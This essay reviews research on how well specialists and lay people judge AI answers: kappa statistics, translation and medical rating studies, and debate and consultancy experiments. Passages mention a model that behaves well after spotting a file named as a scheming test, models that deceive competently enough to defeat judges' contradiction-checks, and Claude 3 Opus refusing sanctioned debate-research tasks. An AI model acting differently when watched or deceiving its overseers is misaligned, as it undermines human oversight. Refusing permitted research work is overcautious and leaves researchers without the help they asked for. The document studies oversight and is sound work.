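Without an answer key, developers often check whether judges agree with each other. Raw agreement can be misleading. Suppose two people each mark 85% of an AI system's answers as acceptable, and they agree on 80% of them. If they had marked answers at random at those rates, both would have accepted 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25% and both would have rejected 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25%, so they would have agreed on 74.5% by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, gives the share of the possible improvement on luck that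 they achieved:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.745}{1 - 0.745} \approx 0.22$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so 80% agreement is weak here. Both people reject the same 5% of the answers, but they disagree about another 20%. If each had accepted half the answers, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed less often, 72.6% of the time, but if chance agreement was about 50%, their kappa would be about 0.45.

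A high kappa still does not mean that anyone is right. Two people who both believe that herbal remedies never interact with medicines will agree perfectly about such interactions and make the same mistakes. On yes-or-no questions of fact, exactly one of two people who disagree is right, so if they agree on 80% of the questions, their average accuracy can be anywhere from 10% to 90%.

### A fair comparison of two pools

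Suppose a developer wants to know whether pharmacists judge doses better than crowdworkers. Both groups should see the same answers and have the same tools, time and training in how to judge. If only the pharmacists can search a drug database, any advantage they show may come from the database. Screening can also distort the result. Rahman and colleagues chose their 68 judges from 650 candidates, and carefully screened crowdworkers might beat unscreened pharmacists.

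Pay is harder to equalise, because few pharmacists will work for a crowdworker's wage. It may also affect how hard people try. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which crowdworkers made decisions with AI help. Of these, 47 mentioned both a flat payment and a bonus. Researchers usually set the rate without explaining how, and some studies did not describe the pay at all. A study that compares pools of judges could offer a random half of each pool a bonus for accuracy, to see whether money changes the result.

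Researchers can randomly assign participants to receive a bonus, but they cannot randomly assign them to be pharmacists. Pharmacists and other participants will also differ in age, schooling and familiarity with AI, and any of these could account for part of the gap in how well they judge. This may not matter to a developer choosing whom to hire, but it does matter to anyone who wants to know whether pharmaceutical knowledge itself helps.

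The results should include accuracy per judgement and the accuracy of the final answer for a fixed budget. Say a pharmacist is right 90% of the time and costs $4 a judgement, while a crowdworker is right 70% of the time and costs $0.80. For $4 the developer can buy one pharmacist's judgement or a majority vote of five crowdworkers, which would be right 84% of the time if their mistakes were independent. The pharmacist is more accurate at that price, and by a wider margin if the crowdworkers tend to make the same mistakes. Correct judgements per dollar is a worse measure of value because it can favour cheap judges who are only guessing. The crowdworker would score 0.88 and the pharmacist 0.23, but someone who tossed a coin for $0.80 would also beat the pharmacist, with 0.63.

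### How many judgements are enough?

Small differences between pools take a lot of data to detect. Suppose one group is really right 70% of the time and the other 75%. A common standard is an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The number of judgements needed from each group is then

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.70 \times 0.30 + 0.75 \times 0.25)}{(0.75 - 0.70)^2} \approx 1{,}250$$

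The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. If the real gap were ten points instead of five, about 290 judgements per group would be enough.

The formula assumes that the judgements are independent, as they roughly are if each one comes from a different person. Most studies ask each person several questions to save money, and someone who is careless on one is likely to be careless on the next. With *m* questions per person and a correlation of ρ between one person's results, researchers must multiply the number of judgements the formula gives by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. If ρ is 0.1 and each person answers ten questions, each group needs about 2,400 judgements from 240 people. With 100 questions each, it needs 13,600 judgements from 136 people. At this correlation, each group needs at least about 125 people, however many questions each person answers. Crowdworkers are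 easy to recruit in those numbers, but researchers would also need to find 125 pharmacists, and then 125 tax lawyers to check whether the result holds in another field.

A search of papers published since 2025 found no experiment that keeps an oversight scheme fixed and changes only whether specialists or lay people judge, though the search was narrow and may have missed one. The closest match was Rahman and colleagues' study, which compared 34 people who held mainstream views about COVID-19 with 34 who were sceptical of them. The groups did not differ in expertise. After a debate, the mainstream group was right 71% of the time and the sceptics 69%. After ordinary consultancy, the mainstream group was right 56% of the time and the sceptics 64%. If that reversal is real, which group judges better depends on the scheme, and a developer would have to test the two together. But both gaps are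 smaller than the roughly 12 points that the study could reliably detect with about 220 sessions per figure, even if every session had come from a different person.

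## When do specialists judge better than lay people?

There is no direct comparison of specialists and lay people inside an oversight scheme, so the best evidence comes from simpler tasks. The clearest comparison is in translation, where both groups have scored the same sentences on the same scale.

### Professional translators and crowdworkers

In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) collected ten translations of the same news articles for each of two language pairs, English to German and Chinese to English. People wrote three of the German translations and two of the English ones, and machines produced the rest. Crowdworkers and professional translators scored each sentence from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). All the raters were native speakers of the language they were judging and could read the rest of the article.

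| Translation | Crowdworkers' average | Professionals' average |
|---|---|---|
| German, first human version | 5.31 | 5.16 |
| German, second human version | 5.20 | 4.90 |
| German, human paraphrase | 5.04 | 4.32 |
| German, each group's top machine | 5.11 | 3.95 |
| German, each group's bottom machine | 4.85 | 3.32 |
| English, first human version | 5.09 | 4.34 |
| English, second human version | 5.03 | 4.29 |
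| English, each group's top machine | 5.11 | 4.03 |
| English, each group's bottom machine | 4.83 | 3.89 |

The professionals scored every human version above every machine version. In English, the crowdworkers ranked a machine version first and one of the two human versions seventh out of ten. They also saw much less difference between good and bad work. Their best and worst German scores were 0.46 points apart, compared with 1.84 for the professionals.

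Linguists reworded an existing German translation as freely as they could. Professionals still ranked this paraphrase above every machine translation, while crowdworkers ranked it below two of them. Freitag and colleagues believe crowdworkers prefer literal translations because these are easier to rate. If they are right, hiring more crowdworkers would not correct the error.

The professionals' advantage may not come entirely from knowledge. Three professionals rated each sentence, but only one crowdworker did. This makes the professionals' averages steadier, though it cannot explain why the crowdworkers' scores were so close together. Crowdworkers who hurried and gave almost every sentence a 5 would produce that pattern. Whether professionals know more or just take more care matters to a developer choosing whom to hire if better pay or screening could get the same care from crowdworkers.

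Translations also have no answer key. Freitag and colleagues' standard was a separate panel of six professionals who marked every error, usually counting five points for a major error and one for a minor one. The study therefore measured who agrees with professional translators, and professionals might like the way other professionals write. But taste cannot explain most of the result, because errors of accuracy accounted for 62% of the penalty points given to machine translations in German and 70% in English.

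Freitag and colleagues argue that inexperienced raters can give useful scores while machine translation is poor, but that noise and bias in those scores may hide differences in quality once it improves. The same is probably true of the medicine answer. Anyone would reject advice to take fifty tablets at once, but it takes a pharmacist to notice a dose that is safe for most adults and dangerous for someone with weak kidneys. Lay judges may therefore be good enough early in training but not later. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, cites several studies in which reward models and automatic scorers already did better than non-expert raters, and concludes that in many cases only the best human judgements can improve them further.

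### Questions written to defeat non-specialists

GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions from 2023, compares specialists with skilled non-specialists who can use the web. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the questions so that people outside the field cannot answer them even with a search engine, according to There's AI For That's *GPQA Diamond*. Picking the right option is close to what a judge does when choosing between AI answers. Web access does not make up for missing knowledge on questions like these, though it may on easier ones, such as the maximum dose of a medicine, which is printed in a leaflet that anyone can find.

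Diamond, the best-known part of GPQA, exaggerates the gap between specialists and lay people. According to Inside Job's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), it contains 198 questions that both specialist checkers got right and most non-specialists got wrong. Choosing questions this way would create a gap even between equals. If two specialists and one lay person each had a 60% chance of answering any question correctly, the specialists would still score 100% and the lay person zero on the questions chosen. GPQA's questions do need advanced training, so the real gap is probably large, but results on Diamond cannot show how large.

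Specialists also do worse on Diamond than this selection would suggest. Inside Job reports that people with doctoral-level knowledge score 69.7%. They are presumably not the original checkers, who by definition got the questions right. A specialist may be unable to answer a question that two others can, perhaps because he or she works in another branch of the same science.

### Specialist pools in training data

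Translation ratings and exam questions differ from the comparisons that developers use in RLHF. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected more than 40,000 such comparisons for the chip company NVIDIA in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Judges of science and mathematics answers needed a relevant degree, judges of code needed experience as software engineers, and judges of answers in other languages had to be fluent in them. A general pool with lower entry requirements judged the remaining answers. Over 6,400 people took part, and three to five of them judged each pair of answers. They could search the web but not use a language model.

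Reward models that NVIDIA trained on this data scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, two tests of how well a model judges answers. Earlier reward models scored about ten points lower.

The design cannot show how much of the gain came from expertise, because each pool judged different tasks. The dataset was also more than four times as large as NVIDIA's previous one, with longer conversations and more kinds of task. To isolate expertise, NVIDIA could have given the same coding pairs to the engineers and the general pool, trained one reward model on each pool's choices, and tested both models on coding problems with known answers.

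Agreement between the judges is no better as evidence. Weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.894 for science, 0.897 for code and 0.896 for the general pool. Filtering is one reason these figures are high. Suppose five engineers score a pair −2, −1, 1, 2 and 2, where negative scores favour the first answer and positive scores the second. NVIDIA would keep only the three closest scores (1, 2 and 2), so the published data would show every engineer preferring the second answer, even though two of the five preferred the first. NVIDIA also dropped pairs on which even the three closest scores were far apart.

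The pools differed clearly only in how firm their verdicts were, and this may have nothing to do with expertise. Scale AI supplied the general, science and coding judges, who mostly gave firm verdicts. A second company, Translated, supplied the multilingual judges, who more often called one answer only slightly better. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its judges to give stronger verdicts, though the multilingual questions may also have been easier.

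### How often clinicians agree

If specialists know the right answer, they should usually give the same one. In HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of medical answers, 186 physicians decided whether AI answers met written criteria on matters such as emergency referrals. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, reanalysed 60,896 of these decisions about 29,511 cases, most of which were judged by exactly two physicians. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

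OpenAI's figure for agreement between physicians is lower, at 55% to 75%. The two figures probably measure different things. The physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so two of them would often agree by chance. Borgohain and Mariathas also report macro F1, which gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" verdicts. On this measure the physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 depending on the theme, close to OpenAI's range. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is roughly 0.36, compared with about 0.45 for Ouyang and colleagues' contractors. The tasks were too different for this to count against the physicians, but a developer cannot assume that specialists will agree with each other more than lay judges do.

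If every criterion has one right verdict, this much disagreement means that the physicians' average accuracy cannot be much above 89%. Removing unusually strict or lenient physicians would barely reduce the disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outliers, it fell by 0.06 percentage points. Differences between individual physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance.

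Missing information mattered more. Other physicians had sorted some of the questions by the kind of uncertainty they involved. Where a question was ambiguous or left out something important, physicians disagreed about the answer in 28.0% of cases. Where the only uncertainty was in medicine itself, they disagreed in 13.4%, almost the same as the 13.2% for questions with no uncertainty. If a patient asks about a dose without mentioning their kidney disease, one pharmacist may assume a healthy adult and approve the answer, while another marks it down for failing to ask. Telling both pharmacists about the kidney disease may help more than adding a third pharmacist. But ambiguity and missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

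Some of the remaining disagreement may come from physicians being inconsistent in their own judgments. HealthBench can't measure this because no physician saw the same case twice, but Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists diagnosed the same breast biopsies twice. For atypia, a borderline finding, they repeated their first diagnosis only 53% of the time.

Mental health is another area where clinicians often differ. For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers from AI models in conversations about serious mental health problems, such as psychosis and suicidal thoughts. They agreed 71–77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable, which OpenAI calls "fair". Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be between 0.42 and 0.54 if they approved half the answers,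 but between 0.09 and 0.28 if they approved 80%. Some of the disagreement may be about values, such as how firmly to contradict someone's delusion.

### Knowing a subject and judging an argument

A judge in a debate needs to weigh claims, which is a different skill from knowing the subject. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work on forecasting as a warning that political experts may forecast worse than non-experts, although there is also evidence that expertise reduces bias. The amateur superforecasters in Tetlock's Good Judgment Project stayed accurate for years, even with limited time and information. Their success came partly from methods others could learn, and a short course in probability still improved people's forecasts a year or two later.

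Like forecasting world events, judging a debate about medicines requires people to decide how much weight to give a piece of evidence. Suppose a debater cites a trial in which a double dose did no harm. A pharmacist may know that the trial included only healthy young adults. A lay judge with good habits may not know this but will ask who took part, and the other debater can then answer. The lay judge will learn of the limitation only if that debater is competent and the judge can understand the answer, while the pharmacist can recognize it even if nobody raises it.

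Feedback may explain why translators did so well and political experts did not. A translator who misunderstands a phrase may hear about it from an editor within days. A political expert may wait years to find out whether a forecast was right, and can then blame unforeseeable events. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis and colleagues at the AI Security Institute similarly contrast physicists, who can easily test their ideas and so correct their mistakes, with psychologists, who find this harder. A developer should therefore ask how often a specialist finds out that they were wrong, as well as how long they have been in the job.

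### Why expertise may not carry over

Expertise can be narrower than a job title. Borgohain and Mariathas connect their results to the long-standing finding that a doctor's performance on one case does not predict their performance on the next, which is known as case specificity. In a study of 6,342 medical students, about 80% of the variation in errors came from the individual question. This is probably because much of what specialists know is about particular things. A pharmacist who fills prescriptions for blood-pressure tablets every day may know their interactions by heart but still have to look up those of a rare cancer drug, as a careful lay person would. This is dangerous if the pharmacist doesn't realise they need to look them up.

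Borgohain and Mariathas also checked whether physicians disagreed less about cases in their own specialty, and found no effect. But they had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases OpenAI had assigned, so the test could easily have missed an effect. The test also measured only agreement, and physicians outside their specialty might agree on the same wrong answer.

A qualification is a crude way to choose judges. NVIDIA required a degree in a relevant subject, but a chemistry degree does not make someone a good judge of every chemistry answer. Testing applicants on the kind of question they will judge would be more informative, and would make it harder for people with false credentials to be chosen.

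Specialists' experience may also fail to carry over to the work of AI systems, because they have learned to look for the mistakes that people make. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI system that designs a test for scheming (the covert pursuit of a hidden goal) and names the file "scheming_test.py". The model under test might see the name and behave well as a result. A human researcher is unlikely to make this mistake, so an experienced reviewer might never think to check for it.

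### When the model knows more than the specialist

AI systems now outscore specialists on some of the tests that once showed the value of expertise. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, according to a review by Vellum, an AI software company, of the results OpenAI published with the model in September 2026. Specialists scored 69.7%.

On questions of this kind, a specialist who overrules the model will usually be wrong. The model gets 4% of the questions wrong. Even if the specialist got all of those right, the specialist would be wrong and the model right on another 30.3% of the questions. So when exactly one of them is right, it is the model at least 88% of the time.

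This is a good reason not to hire a chemist to mark an exam that the model could mark better, but a weaker reason to replace chemists as judges. Specialists wrote and checked the questions, and nobody could have scored the model without their answers. An exam also tests whether someone can find an answer alone, while a judge sees the answer and often the reasoning. A chemist who could not have solved a problem may still spot a wrong step in the solution. A developer who relies on the model also has to find the 4% of answers that are wrong, and the model's own assessment is least useful for those.

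### The move to specialist raters

Companies have been shifting the work towards specialists. In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI laid off at least 500 of the generalist "AI tutors" who helped develop its chatbot Grok, according to a Business Insider report cited in Reuters' *xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Generalist AI Tutors* (2025). They were about a third of the 1,500-person team, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk's xAI Lays Off 500 Employees Tasked With Training Grok*. In a post quoted in Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025), xAI promised to increase its team of specialist tutors tenfold, in fields including science, finance and medicine.

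Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic were also hiring specialists, and treat this as a sign that specialists' judgements are valuable even to companies with the strongest models. This is indirect evidence at best, because specialists do other work besides judging. The clinicians who advised OpenAI on mental health also wrote ideal answers and gave general guidance, and a company may want specialists more for the answers they write than for their ratings.

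It is unclear whether the shift has continued. In June, Miller (2026) reported in *xAI Freezes Specialist Hiring for Grok Chatbot Amid Regulatory Pressure* that xAI had stopped hiring specialists for Grok. No established news outlet appears to have confirmed this, and there is little public evidence about what other companies did later in 2026.

Cost alone would not stop a large company from using specialists. Entrepreneur reported xAI's pay for tutors as $45 to $100 an hour. At 25 ratings an hour, the pace of Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers, each rating would cost $1.80 to $4, and ten million would cost $18 million to $40 million. Specialists would probably work more slowly on long answers, which would raise the cost. Gehrmann also points out that people with the expertise to judge long answers are notoriously hard to hire.

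This matters less when a developer only wants to compare finished systems. Freitag and colleagues estimated that a reliable ranking of their German translations needed about 950 professional ratings per system, and the harder Chinese–English task needed about 3,700. Six people could supply that many ratings, but with so few judges, one person's habits can affect the result. On the Chinese–English task, the strictest translator gave 26% more penalty points than average and the most lenient gave 29% fewer. The researchers therefore gave each translator work from all ten systems, so that a strict judge was equally strict with each system. Training needs far more judgements, which is why developers are interested in giving lay judges AI help or training AI judges on specialists' decisions.

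### Questions that specialists have not settled

More money and more specialists do not settle a question when the field has not agreed on an answer. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish "crisp" research tasks, on which experts reliably agree, from "fuzzy" ones, on which reasonable experts may disagree. Proving a theorem is a crisp task, while deciding what a paper's results imply is a fuzzy one.

Research on whether an AI system is safe involves many fuzzy tasks. Nobody can safely give an advanced system the chance to do serious harm and wait to see what happens, so researchers run substitute tests, such as tests of honesty, and judge what the results imply about the system's behaviour elsewhere. They also have to combine the results into one estimate of the risk. If ten experiments find no problem but all depend on the same assumption, one specialist might count them as ten pieces of evidence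 and another as little more than one, and the specialists' qualifications would not show which of them is right.

Specialists can also agree and be wrong, because they learned the same things from the same teachers. Bowkis and colleagues recall that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the aether, a substance they believed carried light waves. A panel of the best physicists of 1880 would probably have endorsed it. Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905 eventually changed physicists' minds, and the delay did little harm. But if a panel of safety researchers shares a mistaken belief about how to test an AI system, the developer may release a dangerous system before any experiment exposes the mistake.

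## Can AI assistance let lay people judge specialist work?

A developer would need far fewer specialists if an AI system could help ordinary people judge as well as specialists do. Three experiments between 2022 and 2024 suggested that this might work. Later researchers chose questions that gave people less information to work with and got much weaker results.

### The early experiments

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial of sandwiching at Anthropic. The researchers hired ten people through the data-labelling company Surge AI and gave each 100 multiple-choice questions. Five answered exam questions, some at school level and some for professionals. The other five answered questions about short stories that take 15 to 30 minutes to read, with a limit of five minutes. No specialists took part, because the researchers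 could mark the answers with an existing key.

People who could talk to a chatbot scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot alone on both tasks, and up to 36 points higher than they had without it.

These figures leave out one person from each group. Without help, one got 84% of the exam questions right, compared with 57% for the other four, and one got 89% of the story questions right, compared with 49% for the others. Both beat the chatbot. Bowman and colleagues excluded them because sandwiching requires people who know less than the model. Excluding them makes sense when testing the chatbot's help, but a developer hiring judges would want both, unless they had looked up answers or ignored the time limit.

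*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested debate on similar stories at New York University. The 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from the university's debating team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning for six years. The judge chose between two answers to a question about a story that only the debaters had read. The judges were lay people with respect to the story, but they had far more practice with arguments than most crowdworkers.

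In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters and hired judges. They recruited 30 people through the annotation platform Pareto, trained them, and kept the 21 who agreed most with the others and explained their verdicts best. They did not select for accuracy, because a developer without an answer key could not. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the debater used the one a model rated most persuasive.

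| Experiment | Debaters or adviser | No help | One adviser, wrong half the time | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | Not tested | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Michael and colleagues estimated that people who had read the stories could get about 92.5% of their questions right. If the same is true of Khan and colleagues' questions, debate closed about 86% of the gap between judges with no help and people who had read the story, and a single adviser closed about 55%.

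GPT-4 was a poor debater in the New York experiment. More than a third of the text it quoted in debates had already been quoted. It was also unconvincing when it argued alone for the wrong answer. Judges were right 87% of the time in those cases, but only 74% when it argued for the right answer. Human advisers who argued for the wrong answer, by contrast, fooled the judge 40% of the time. Debate has little to add when the judge can already tell that an adviser is arguing for the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues found support for this in tests with AI judges, where more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate and more persuasive lone advisers made it less accurate.

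The New York judges were often too sure of themselves. They gave a probability for each answer, and the researchers scored them with

$$\text{score} = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t$$

where *p* is the probability they gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times they asked for another round. Someone who says 50% and stops at once scores −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates between people, but between −1.16 and −1.24 in the other three conditions, so they would have done better by refusing to choose. They were right at least 74% of the time in all three, but they lost heavily when they were confident and wrong. This matters if a developer plans to call in a specialist only when a lay judge is unsure.

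### Answering what you know and copying the rest

Bowman and colleagues thought people had beaten the chatbot partly by cross-examining it. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the experiment and suspect that, on the exam questions, people answered the ones they knew and copied the chatbot's answers to the rest. People sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

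This strategy can produce a large gain. Suppose someone knows 40% of the answers, and the chatbot is right 65% of the time whether or not the person knows the answer. The two together will score 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.65 = 79%, which is 14 points better than the chatbot. If *k* is the share of answers the person knows and *m* is the chatbot's accuracy, then

$$\text{gain over the chatbot} = k(1 - m)$$

The same person adds only 2 points to a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, and nothing to one that knows everything the person knows.

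The message counts are only indirect evidence that people did this. People probably asked more about the hardest questions, which they were also more likely to get wrong, so the counts do not show that asking more caused their mistakes. Recchia and colleagues also found no such pattern for the story questions, where people had beaten the chatbot by about as much. For those questions, people had part of the story in front of them, and the chatbot could help them find the relevant passage.

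### Questioning a model that is usually right

To make this strategy useless, Recchia and colleagues chose questions that few people could answer. In their first study, 192 people recruited through Prolific each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They answered once, questioned an OpenAI model and then answered again, and they could not look anything up. The researchers had picked the questions so that the model's answer was right for three of the four, and they told participants that the model was right most of the time but not always.

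The conversation raised people's accuracy from 55% to 71%, but the model alone scored 75%, so they would have done better by copying it every time. Their initial score of 55% with two options suggests that they knew only about 10% of the answers, so even perfect use of the earlier strategy would have put them just 2.5 points ahead of the model.

Each of the 192 participants saw one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of them answered it correctly. But their overall accuracy implies that they also failed to accept about 100 of the model's 576 right answers, which more than offset this gain.

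Even the 72 successes overstate how well people caught mistakes. In 20 cases the model switched to the right answer when the participant asked. In 12 others the participant already knew the answer, broke the rules, seemed to have clicked the wrong option or learned nothing useful. In the remaining 40, about a fifth of the 192, people caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer by asking in several ways. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would fail against a model that deceives competently or is consistently wrong.

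People who catch 38% of a model's mistakes and reject 18% of its right answers improve on its accuracy only if the model is right less than about 68% of the time. GPT-6 Astra is right 96% of the time on GPQA Diamond, and they would lower that to about 80%. People who knew the model was that good would probably overrule it less often, but they would then catch fewer mistakes too. Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, which also found that when the AI was better than the people, the two together usually did worse than the AI alone.

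Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before they questioned it. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. But when the model was wrong, those who had read both arguments were clearly more likely to get the answer right. They also moved less towards the model's answer overall. The researchers had not planned to compare accuracy on the model's mistakes, so another study needs to confirm that result. If it holds, a short debate helps most with the mistakes people would never catch by simply deferring to the model.

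### Online research and false confidence

Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and access to the web in their second study, because seven minutes with a chatbot and no other source is a harsh test. They hired 106 British freelancers through Upwork, most of whom had a degree. Each answered 48 questions in similar subjects over several weeks, for $17.50 a question. For each question, the freelancers gave a first estimate, read an answer from GPT-4, and then researched it online for about 20 minutes without using any other AI system. GPT-4's answers were right for 75% of the questions. Half of the freelancers also received six suggestions from GPT-4 of things to look up when checking its answer.

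The suggestions did not help. People who received them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for people who did not. Specialists reviewed the suggestions for the questions GPT-4 got wrong and judged that only about 40% would send a lay person in a useful direction.

On average, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Paying the second group of recruits a $15 bonus for each correct answer did not prevent this. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and trust evidence that supports what one already believes. For example, someone who has just read that an operation is safe will search for its benefits and find them.

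Confirmation bias is a plausible explanation, but misleading web pages could have had the same effect. GPT-4 learned from text like what the freelancers were reading, so a question the model got wrong might also mislead a careful person who had never seen its answer. To separate the two explanations, researchers could have some people research a question before seeing the model's answer and others after.

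A further ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer, and they were right 73% of the time. Seeing GPT-4's answer therefore improved accuracy almost no more than 20 minutes with a search engine did, but it may have made people's scores more alike. Scores in the group that saw GPT-4's answer without the suggestions had a standard deviation of 4 points. If each answer had been an independent guess with a 74% chance of success, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 6 points. We would expect the narrower spread if most people followed GPT-4, because anyone who always did so would score exactly 75%. The ten people without AI had a standard deviation of 12 points. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, better than all 106 freelancers who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two others scored only 50% and 58%.

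Ten people are too few to show that AI answers hold back the best judges. But differences between individuals were also large in the other experiments. Michael and colleagues' top two judges were right in all 36 debates they judged between people, and the two participants Bowman and colleagues excluded did better alone than the chatbot did. A developer might gain as much by testing applicants and keeping the best as by giving everyone an assistant.

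Participants in the second study who had worked or trained in medicine or law did not get detectably different results from the others. The analysis could have missed an effect of expertise, though, because it averaged each person's results over all four subjects, and only 12 of the 48 questions were medical. A doctor who scored 90% instead of 74% on those 12 would have raised their overall score by only 4 percentage points, and only about 16 participants had a medical background.

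### Judges who distrust the adviser

Rahman and colleagues tested whether strong opinions about topics such as vaccines and masks change the value of AI help. They compared judges with mainstream and sceptical views on COVID-19. Each judge first judged a claim alone, then heard either a debate between two copies of GPT-4o or a single adviser that was wrong about half the time. The researchers took the correct answers from scientific papers.

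The table shows how each group's accuracy changed. The last two columns, calculated from the published session counts, show how often judges ended up with the adviser's answer.

| Judges' views | Change after debate | Change after one adviser | Accepted the adviser when it was right | Accepted it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | +6.9 points | −7.5 points | 86% | 71% |
| Sceptical | +7.0 points | +5.0 points | 82% | 53% |

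Debate helped both groups by the same amount. A single adviser made the mainstream judges less accurate than they had been on their own, because they believed it nearly as often when it was wrong as when it was right. When the sceptics started with the correct answer and the adviser argued against it, they kept their answer 61% of the time, compared with 40% for the mainstream judges.

This is direct but weak evidence that the make-up of a pool can change how well a scheme works. Debate's 15-point advantage over the single adviser among mainstream judges is too large to put down to chance, but its 5-point advantage among sceptics could be chance (*p* = 0.2). The difference between these two advantages could also be chance (*p* = 0.13).

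Even if the difference is real, sceptics are not better judges in general. Half the advisers in this experiment argued for something false, which favours people who doubt what they hear. At the rates in the table, the sceptics would lose their lead once the adviser was right more than about 80% of the time, because they would reject too many correct answers. The people best at catching a system that often lies may therefore be poor supervisors of one that is nearly always right. Developers do not know in advance which kind of system they have, so a scheme that works equally well for both groups of judges, as debate did here, is safer than one that depends on choosing the right judges.

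### Judges who cannot follow the subject

Some of the New York University researchers tried to create a much wider gap in knowledge. They asked people who had never programmed to say which of two outputs a short piece of code would produce. In half the sessions, language models argued for both outputs, and in the other half a single model argued for one. The judges also had a search engine. If people could judge code they did not understand, they might one day be able to judge AI systems that know more than any specialist.

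The researchers ran two small pilots, each with five judges and 20 sessions, and then dropped the project. The first used easy questions, and GPT-4 Turbo argued so badly for the wrong output that judges did well even with a single adviser. The second used harder questions, and Claude 3 Opus made obvious mistakes whichever side it was on. It also refused to help whenever the instructions hinted at misleading someone. The judges did well only because the models were bad at misleading them, so the researchers did not count the result for or against debate. The judges barely used the search engine and opened fewer than one web page per session on average. Models have become much better at programming since 2024, so the experiment would be worth repeating.

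A more recent paper, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), used only AI judges. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model decided whether the solution was correct. The judge could see the whole problem. In the comparison condition, the strong model defended its solution without a critic.

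The researchers tested five pairs of strong and weak models. In three pairs, adding the critic raised the judge's macro F1 score by 7 to 16 points, mostly because judges rejected wrong solutions that they would otherwise have accepted. In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference.

Debate worked in the pairs where the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairs where it failed, neither condition held. One judge summarised the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Among the correct verdicts that reviewers examined, it worked through the problem itself in 67–82% when there was no critic, but in only 16–31% when there was one. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and because the two conditions were always met or missed together, the experiment cannot show which mattered more.

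A critic could help a judge that was able to solve few of the problems itself. Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the logic puzzles alone, while the model it was judging solved 62.5%, yet a critic raised the judge's score by 14 points. Each puzzle shows several examples of a pattern, so the judge could test a proposed rule against them even if it would never have thought of the rule. People may behave differently, but the finding suggests that human experiments could measure whether lay judges can check a critic's claims and whether they do.

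### Which tasks suit lay judges with help?

Lay judges did best when the deciding evidence was something they could understand once someone pointed it out. In Michael and colleagues' and Khan and colleagues' experiments, the judges had not read the stories, but they could read a quoted sentence as well as the debaters could. Much real work is like this. A lay judge can check whether a maximum dose matches the leaflet, whether a contract contains a particular clause, whether a summary leaves out a main point, or whether a program crashes when someone types in a negative number.

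AI assistance is less useful when the judge needs training to understand the evidence. On Recchia and colleagues' questions about surgery and evidence law, lay people could find relevant pages but could not reliably tell whether a rule applied to the case. For the same reason, a developer should still ask a pharmacist whether the results of a trial in healthy adults apply to a patient with weak kidneys.

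Whether lay judges are worth using also depends on the model's accuracy. They can help a lot when the model is often wrong about things they know. When it is nearly always right, its rare mistakes look much like its correct answers, and people who have learned to trust it have little reason to check closely. Even then, patients may know things the model does not, such as which other tablets they took that morning, and can catch mistakes that depend on those facts.

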